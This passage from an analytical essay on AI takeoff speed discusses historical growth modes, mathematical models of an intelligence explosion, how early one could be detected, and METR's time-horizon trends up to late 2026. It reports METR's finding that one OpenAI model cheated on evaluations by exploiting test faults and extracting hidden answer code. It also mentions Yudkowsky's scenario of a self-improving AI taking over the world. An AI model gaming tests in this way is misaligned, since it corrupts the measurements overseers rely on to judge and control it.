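The date of 2020 looks odd because the fitted model treats the industrial revolution as a long transition that was still under way. This is also why the economy doubled in about 15 years instead of 6.3. If another transition brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, used the observed 15 years and speed-ups of 60 and 250 times to forecast a doubling time of between a week and a month, but those inputs give three weeks to three months.

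This forecast is based on two past transitions, or three if the growth of brains belongs in the series. If Hanson is right that each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution, the next has only a one in three chance of falling between the past two, because it is equally likely to be the lowest, the middle or the highest of the three. Even with three past speed-ups, the chance that the next falls within their range is only one half.

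The timing is even less certain. Hanson got dates for the next transition ranging from 1963 to 2162, depending on which earlier mode he used and how he measured its length. When he refitted his preferred model to the data available in 1900, it gave nearly the right doubling time for industry but put the transition at about 2060 instead of 2020.

As with Laplace's rule, the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If each year is a trial, two transitions in two million years gives a rate of one per million years. But Hanson counts nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which makes two transitions in 26 doublings. If the economy doubles every 15 years, that rate gives about a 1.5% chance of another transition in the next three years.

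There may not have been separate modes at all, since the same history could be the result of continuous acceleration, as Holden Karnofsky says in *A note on historical economic growth*. Hanson tested a hyperbola, but it fitted his data much worse than separate modes did and reached infinite output in 2004. Curves like this have a poor reputation as forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used one to extrapolate the world's population, and it became infinite on 13 November 2026. But the better fit of Hanson's modes is not strong evidence for them, because the data for prehistoric populations are guesses. His abstract concludes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

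### Could one project pull far ahead?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects a 2008 debate in which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about where growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly, perhaps within weeks or even hours, that it could take over the world. Hanson also expected sudden change, with the economy doubling every few weeks, but he thought the growth would be spread across many competing participants.

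Hanson argues that the more parts a system has, the more smoothly it should improve, because most gains are small and come from the people who build and use it. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement in one usually makes the tractor only slightly better. The world economy has the most parts of all. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, also from 2008, Hanson argued that only something affecting nearly every activity could change the economy's growth rate, and that cheap machines able to replace human workers would do this. He thought these machines would probably be computer copies of human brains. Such copies could be enormously productive without any one of them being much cleverer than the rest.

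Yudkowsky answered that an AI might not need the rest of the economy, because the gains from improving its own thinking stay inside one system. A tractor's parts, by contrast, don't help design better parts. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, doubted that superintelligence is possible at all, but sided with Hanson if it is.

Technological jumps have sometimes given one project a long lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* puts American spending on them at roughly 1% of a year's GDP, spread over a few years, so the lead took only a fairly small part of one economy. The *Great Eastern* was also far ahead of every other ship, but it did not benefit its owners. A lead matters only if its holder can turn the technology into wealth or power before rivals copy it, and AI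 Impacts did not measure this.

### Weaker versions and human evolution

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different argument for smooth progress in a 2018 essay, and he and Yudkowsky debated it at length in 2021. Christiano argued mainly that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly less capable one. Because companies are looking for profitable uses of AI, they would already be using the weaker system, and it would already have changed the world a great deal. He still expected very fast change. His "slow takeoff", which he defined by how quickly the world economy doubles, is slow only compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky expected.

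Those who expect an abrupt takeoff reply that a weaker version of a technology can exist without mattering much. Cars, for example, changed little about how people travelled until they were good enough to replace horses. The Atlantic crossing supports both sides. Weaker aeroplanes came first, as Christiano's rule predicts, but they had no effect on Atlantic crossings until 1919. Anyone tracking the range of aeroplanes as well as the speed of ships could have predicted the jump. Nuclear weapons are an exception to the rule, because there was no intermediate technology between chemical explosives and fission. Still, most of the trends AI Impacts studied had no large, robust jump, even though the group was looking for such jumps.

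The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from human evolution. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, yet only humans developed advanced technology. He thought this "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, past which a mind becomes far more powerful. The argument doesn't depend on self-improvement, because early humans couldn't redesign their own brains.

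Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for science, technology or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused for millions of years. He argued that AI developers should find such changes sooner because they are trying to make AI useful at every stage. AI Impacts' finding that incidental features jump more often than performance fits this reply. However, developers train language models first of all to predict text, and useful abilities such as writing code are partly a by-product of that training. A commenter on Sempere's essay suggested that a model could improve on trend at predicting text and still jump in reasoning or programming.

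Even the human case looks fast or slow depending on the timescale. By Hanson's figures, the human population took about two million years to grow from 10,000 to 4 million. That was around 150 times as fast as the growth of animal brains, but nobody living through it would have noticed a takeoff. And because it is a single case, it can't show how often a small change in a mind has such large effects.

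### From single measures to general capability

The figure of 0.1% per year applies to one chosen measure. If 38 independent measures each had that chance, the chance of at least one jumping in a given year would be nearly 4%. A sudden advance in some important AI skill is therefore much more likely than one in any particular skill.

The record of jumps on single measures is harder to apply to general capability. If general capability is the average of twenty equally important skills, an AI that suddenly becomes three times as good at one of them raises its average by only 10%, and Hanson's argument about tractors applies. But if a research project needs all twenty skills and an AI has nineteen, gaining the last one lets it do the whole project instead of only assisting, much as aeroplanes gained enough range to cross an ocean. Jumps in general capability would be rarer than jumps on single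 measures under the first assumption, but could be more common under the second. The historical record doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth for AI.

AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is also a problem because it is ten years of progress at the previous rate, which is a much larger advance in a fast-moving field. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Google DeepMind estimates, a sudden ten-thousandfold increase would be only four years ahead of the trend and would not count. AI Impacts found no discontinuities in its two AI trends, chess and image recognition, but it would not have counted a takeoff that squeezed five years of progress into six months.

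Changes in the rate of progress are probably a better comparison than jumps. They were fairly common even in the physical technologies AI Impacts studied, appearing in 15 of 38 trends, though the same selection of cases inflates that number. They often followed a new method, such as powering a car with a jet engine. In AI, the proposed new method is to have AI do the research. None of the 38 trends tracked a technology that could design its own successors, and Sempere warned that his probabilities might hold only while humans do the research.

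## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

A mathematical model can show what would follow if AI systems designed their own successors. Most of the recent modeling work on AI starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Davidson used a simpler form of it to count research trials.

### The standard model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, the model assumes that software improves at the rate

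dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only about 40% faster, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

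growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. Human researchers can therefore keep AI improving at a steady percentage rate only if their number keeps growing.

Full automation changes this because the workforce then consists of software. Suppose that all progress takes the form of making AI systems cheaper to run. A company that needs half as much computing power for each automated researcher can run twice as many on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with A times a constant gives

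growth rate of A = c A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. Every doubling of software quality now has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up with each doubling.

Chan and colleagues express this contest as a returns ratio, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. When r is above 1, A also reaches infinity in the equation at a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The model could still fit well until physical limits pushed r below 1.

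The AI research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

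What A should measure is less clear when software progress makes AI systems more capable instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues have to assume that such gains are worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord points out that a model of running costs describes a "labour explosion", with enormous numbers of researchers who are no cleverer than before. He considers this something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

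### Estimates of the returns ratio

Nobody can measure r in a fully automated laboratory, because there isn't one. Researchers estimate it from the years when people did the work. If software improved at a steady percentage rate during that time, the growing number of researchers must have just made up for the harder ideas. In the equation, this means that

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research labour

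For example, if software quality doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 2. If the number of researchers doubles every four months, r is only 0.67.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares growth in software quality with growth in research effort. It collects estimates of how long researchers took to halve the computing power needed for a given result. The halving time was about 15 months for image recognition, four months for the board game Go, and eight months for training language models, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. The cost of running language models halved every 3.6 months, partly because hardware and profit margins also changed. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months for language models. They concluded that software quality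 has probably grown faster than research effort, which implies an r above 1.

Their figures for algorithms outside AI give less support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Nearly half of the types of algorithm they studied had barely become more efficient over several decades, at least on very large problems, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. AI software has so far improved quickly, like the second group.

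Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who counted the people publishing papers in each of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast. The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. It also leaves out any jump in the number of researchers at the moment of automation, which would speed up the early stages.

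The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also odd. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues themselves say that extra researchers duplicate effort and struggle to divide up the most valuable work. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, and Chan and colleagues don't defend their higher value. Researchers might make each other more productive by sharing results, which could explain a value above 1. However, computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

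A period of steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so changing λ also changes the estimate of β. If r stays at 1.39, setting λ to 1 lowers β to 0.72. Progress would still accelerate, but it would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. Setting λ to 1 while keeping β at 1.01 would wrongly lower r to 0.99, which would rule out an explosion.

Chan and colleagues list other possible errors in the estimates of r. Growth in computing power probably makes the estimates too high, because some software improvements work well only in very large training runs. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which makes them too low. Economists have tested this type of model on growth of a few percent a year, not on a workforce that grows a hundredfold in months or years.

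Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for the ratio λ/β. Both are about 1.39 here only because β is so close to 1. If λ were 0.8 and β were 0.4, the ratio would be 2 and the exponent would be 1.4. The two quantities always cross 1 at the same point, when λ equals β.

### Ord's generation time

The standard equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time. It could be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better method of training, or seconds for a change to the program that gives an AI its instructions and tools.

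Suppose that every round takes three months. A year then has only four rounds, and each produces a finite improvement, so software quality can't become infinite in a finite time and there is no singularity. Quality can still grow much faster than exponentially. If each round squares the previous value, a starting value of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time each round takes has to shrink towards zero. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers double the speed of computer chips in two years and then run on the new chips, they need only one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that. Infinitely many doublings would then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

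A singularity also requires the generation time to shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity. If they take 1, ¼, ⅑ and 1/16 of a year, and so on, infinitely many generations fit into about 20 months, and quality would grow without limit in that time even if each generation added only one unit. According to Ord, a singularity therefore depends much more on how short the generations become than on how much each one achieves.

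Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* by adding a delay to the standard equation. They proved that any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research removes the singularity, however high r is. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values, growth still accelerates sharply, and the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every six months.

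Ord thinks the generation time will probably reach a minimum. Progress would accelerate while generations got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. The first phase would look like an intelligence explosion, and the second like the rival hypothesis of fast but steady progress, only much faster. This could still be dangerous. Ord notes that even if AI made research ten times as fast and there were no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

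His result also limits what anyone can learn from early data. If an AI measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the pattern would never produce a singularity, even if it continued indefinitely. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the process, so no one can determine it from a short stretch of data.

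### How soon could anyone detect an explosion?

Li and colleagues' main model has no delay but adds chance to the standard equation. Improvements arrive at random times, and each raises software quality by a fixed percentage. Better software shortens the average wait for the next improvement. An explosion is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date is random. Li and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' values for illustration and stressed that their results are not forecasts of AI development.

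They then asked how long an observer would need to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In steady growth, improvements keep arriving at the same average rate. In an explosion, each one raises the rate slightly. Because the waiting times are random, a few short ones in a row prove very little. The observer waits for n improvements and then decides, with an error probability of at most 5% in either case. When improvements are small, the number needed is approximately

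n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is 1.645, the value that a standard bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. The other quantity, ℓ, is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement, and it equals (λ − β) × ln(1 + h) for improvements of size h. For 10% improvements:

- ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1.1) ≈ 0.0372, so each improvement raises the arrival rate by about 3.8%
- (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) ≈ 3.19
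- 0.0372^(−2/3) ≈ 8.98
- n ≈ 3.19 × 8.98 ≈ 29

Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30 improvements. The 30th arrives after 11.4 months on average, when software quality has risen 17-fold and improvements are arriving three times as often as at the start. The singularity comes after an average of 17.0 months, which leaves the observer an average of 5.6 months.

The size of the improvements makes a big difference. In this table, the range for the singularity covers 90% of the probability.

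| Size of each improvement | Months to singularity, mean (range) | Improvements needed | Mean months until decision | Mean months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 (15.5–17.9) | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 (13.4–21.0) | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 (9.7–31.9) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 (6.9–57.0) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The date of an intelligence explosion is fairly predictable if progress consists of many small steps, and an observer can recognise the acceleration early. With a few large steps, the explosion could come much earlier or later than expected, and the observer may find out only when it is nearly over.

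Real observers would do worse than the one in the model, who sees every improvement and knows when automation began, the normal rate of progress, and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the normal rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. For 10% improvements, that would take about 14 of the 17 months. Outside observers see only papers and product releases, often long after the research.

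Detecting an explosion early would be more useful if someone could then slow it down. In the model without chance or delay, moving half of the automated workforce to other tasks, such as safety research, makes the singularity take 2.6 times as long to arrive but doesn't prevent it. To turn the explosion into steady exponential growth, the share working on other tasks would have to keep rising, reaching 47% when software quality is ten times its starting value and 85% when it is a thousand times that value. Li and colleagues add that slower growth in capability doesn't guarantee that safety research keeps up.

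### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that accelerating growth in machine intelligence is very unlikely to last. The singularity hypothesis requires this growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs equally strong evidence.

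Thorstad finds little such evidence in the best-known philosophical arguments. David Chalmers argued that a small gain in intelligence could let people design much better machines, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom proposed a model in which AI doubles in intelligence after 7.5 months and becomes infinitely intelligent after 18 months. He based this on the assumption that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

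Thorstad uses the same figure to argue that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He expects AI researchers to face the same problem, because the easy ideas will be gone no matter who does the research.

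This is a good objection to Bostrom's argument but not to the standard model, in which β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In the semiconductor case, transistor numbers doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. That makes r roughly 5, even though ideas became much harder to find. (The research effort included equipment as well as people, and r would be lower for people alone.) Thorstad's stronger objection is that a high return at one time doesn't show that returns will stay high. An explosion that takes AI far beyond human ability needs r to remain above 1 through many doublings, and the available estimates come from a short period of AI history.

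He also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

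The strength of this objection depends on the scale of measurement. Ord explains that the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithms of a player's strength, as defined by the odds of winning. A linear rise in the rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. The objection is also weak if A measures running costs, because halving the cost of an automated researcher doubles the number a company can run.

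It matters more if AI progress comes mainly from better systems. Suppose doubling A raises effective research labour by a factor of 2^m instead of 2. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1/m. With an r of 1.39, an m below 0.72 would prevent an explosion. But Chan and colleagues suggest m could be above 1, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

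### Bottlenecks and computing power

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a task but not the remaining tenth, the task can never be done more than ten times as fast. This limit would prevent a singularity and is a serious problem for the growth Thorstad describes. But a tenfold increase in speed would still compress a decade of AI research into a year. How much a bottleneck matters depends on the share of the work it affects, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

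Computing power may be the most important bottleneck. Millions of automated researchers would have plenty of ideas, but they would have to share a fixed supply of chips to test them. The Forethought report counters that better software also reduces the computing power needed for a given experiment. Past improvements in algorithms did this for both experiments and training runs, and further improvements could too.

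This reply works only if experiments can stay small while the main training runs grow. For example, a company that can run 100 experiments at once, each using 1% of its chips, might double the efficiency of its training. If an experiment needs to reach a fixed level of performance, it now uses half as many chips, and the company can run 200. But if an experiment is informative only at 1% of the scale of the best model, the company can still run only 100, because it will use the more efficient method to train a better model on the same chips, and each experiment must grow with that model.

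Chan and colleagues report that, according to the limited data available, an explosion based on software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments have to. Some methods, including the transformer, the design behind most current language models, help much more at large scale than at small scale, so small experiments can miss their value. But researchers have also predicted the performance of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might become better at this. An experiment that settled whether experiments have to grow with training runs could change the estimated probability of an explosion more than another estimate of r from historical data.

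Training takes time as well as chips, and the largest runs can last three months or more. This sets a minimum time between model generations when an improvement requires a new run. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient training to shorten the runs, and developers can also improve a model after its main training. Both would shorten the time between generations, but neither can reduce it to zero.

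Including hardware research in the model makes an explosion easier to reach. Suppose software and chips each follow the standard equation, and AI does the research in both fields. The size of the workforce then depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip power, and progress accelerates if the two fields' returns ratios add up to more than 1. For example, 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips would be enough, although neither is above 1 on its own. However, the acceleration would probably be slower than with software alone.

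In a 2026 paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied when automating AI research produces explosive growth. They considered both fields together and allowed for tasks that are hard to automate. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that an explosion is possible in principle despite the remaining bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough in both fields. Davidson, Eth and Korinek are among Chan's co-authors, so the agreement between these papers is not independent confirmation.

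### When r could be above or below 1

Values of r just above and just below 1 lead to similar results for years, even though the standard model makes r = 1 look like a sharp boundary between an explosion and a slowdown. The table shows Chan and colleagues' calculation repeated for different values of r, with β kept at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| Returns ratio | Doublings before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
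|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never: each doubling takes 7% longer than the last | |
| 1.05 | 66 | About 10 years |
| 1.2 | 17 | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 9 | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 4 | 9 months |

If r were 1.05, software would have to become nearly 10²⁰ times as good before progress was ten times as fast, and it would probably reach a physical limit first. A sudden takeoff therefore requires an r well above 1, unless most of the acceleration comes from the arrival of millions of automated researchers. Their arrival could speed up progress even if r were below 1, but the effect would then fade.

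Li and colleagues calculated how uncertainty about r affects the timing. They took the interval of 0.73 to 2.09 from one of Ho and Whitfill's subfields and assumed that the logarithm of r is normally distributed. This gives a 74% probability that r is above 1. If it is, the median time from full automation to the singularity is about 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average time is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits.

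The same calculation gives a probability of about 97% for the subfield with the highest estimates. For the subfield with the widest interval, the probability ranges from about 50% to nearly 80%, depending on the shape of the curve. These figures all assume that AI does all AI research, that computing power is not a bottleneck, and that r stays constant.

A model with this much uncertainty about r can't show whether an explosion will happen, but it does make confidence either way hard to defend. The central estimates of r for all three subfields are above 1, so anyone sure that diminishing returns will prevent an explosion needs a reason to put it below 1. Those who are sure of an explosion need to explain why r would stay well above 1 and why experiments wouldn't run short of computing power. The estimates modestly favour a sudden takeoff over fast but steady progress, but only once AI can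 do all of the research. They are not evidence about when that will happen or what goals the resulting AI would have.

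## What trends in AI capabilities show

Much of the argument about how soon AI could do nearly all AI research relies on a single measure from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates an AI system by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this "time horizon" and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

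To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where it has no reliable times. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

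ln(odds of success) = b × log₂(h/t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1.

For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter, and the odds of success there are four times as high, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third. If that rate held up to 99% reliability, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty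 ones could distort the result.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with generative AI. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. This defends the trend well, but it doesn't show that AI can already replace someone who does five-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours, or that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's original tests gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

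### The trend up to late 2026

Most of the figures in this table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026). The GPT-5 figure is higher than originally reported because METR later changed its set of tasks.

| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
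| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Estimates of the doubling time vary by more than a factor of two. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-evaluated 14 systems with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Five months earlier, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had given longer doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He noted that even large increases in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, had not produced any very large jumps by then.

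Most of this disagreement is about which years to include. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

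The most capable systems are the hardest to measure, because METR needs tasks that they fail. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the 95% interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated by exploiting faults in the tests more often than any public model it had examined with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts.

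Some doublings of the time horizon represent more progress than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the recent acceleration more impressive. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, mostly within the easy range, and then every three to four months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, beyond that range.

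On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new set of results that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

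AI systems did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness affects how soon AI could do all of it.

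Other critics doubt that the horizon measures ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks unrealistic and the sample of people small and biased. Automatic scoring leaves little room for judgement, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on real research inside two companies. He puts the 80% horizon for this research at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR has always said that its times apply to a newcomer to a project, who needs much longer than an expert. But Naam says that estimates of that difference only reach a factor of ten, which can't explain the whole gap.

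### From 16 hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

The dates below count from 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Time needed | 50% horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
| Four months | 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| Seven months | 24 months | Spring 2028 |

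Even the slowest of these is earlier than the original METR paper's March 2025 extrapolation, which had AI completing month-long software tasks within five years.

The calculation assumes that the horizon was 16 hours, that it keeps doubling at a constant rate, and that going from two-day to month-long tasks adds only the same kind of difficulty as going from one-hour to two-day tasks. The starting point alone could be badly wrong, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the same trend to 167 and 2,000 hours but leaves out every system above 16 hours, and describes its dates as an extrapolation and not a forecast.

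The dates are also for a 50% success rate on well-specified tasks. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. Reaching a one-month horizon from there would take 5.4 doublings, which moves the date from June 2027 to February 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months.

The reported result for GPT-6 Astra is an early test of these trends. A seven-month doubling time would have brought the time horizon to a 40-hour week in February 2027, and a four-month doubling time would have done so in October 2026. OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, so the faster trends have fit better so far. However, METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so they aren't strictly comparable.

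### A jump on one test and a steady index

Progress looks much more abrupt on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently they learn to solve them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects an AI to the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports the 99.9% that OpenAI advertised. That score relied on a special harness that OpenAI's rivals couldn't use, so only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores.

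The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no such jump. It combines 37 benchmarks (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. Extending that slope to September 2026 gives 164 points from o1-mini, the earliest model in the series, and 167 from o1. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

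These results are compatible because a test score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. An AI that is far too weak for a test scores almost nothing, however much it improves, and then most of the rise happens over a short range of ability. Suppose that each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success on a test by 2.3, a number chosen here to match ARC-AGI-3. Half a year of progress adds seven points, which multiplies the odds by 2.3⁷, or about 340. This has very different effects at different stages:

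- From 0.0015%, the score rises to 0.5%, and hardly anyone notices.
- From 0.5%, it rises to 63%.
- From 63%, it rises to 99.8%, and the test is no longer useful.

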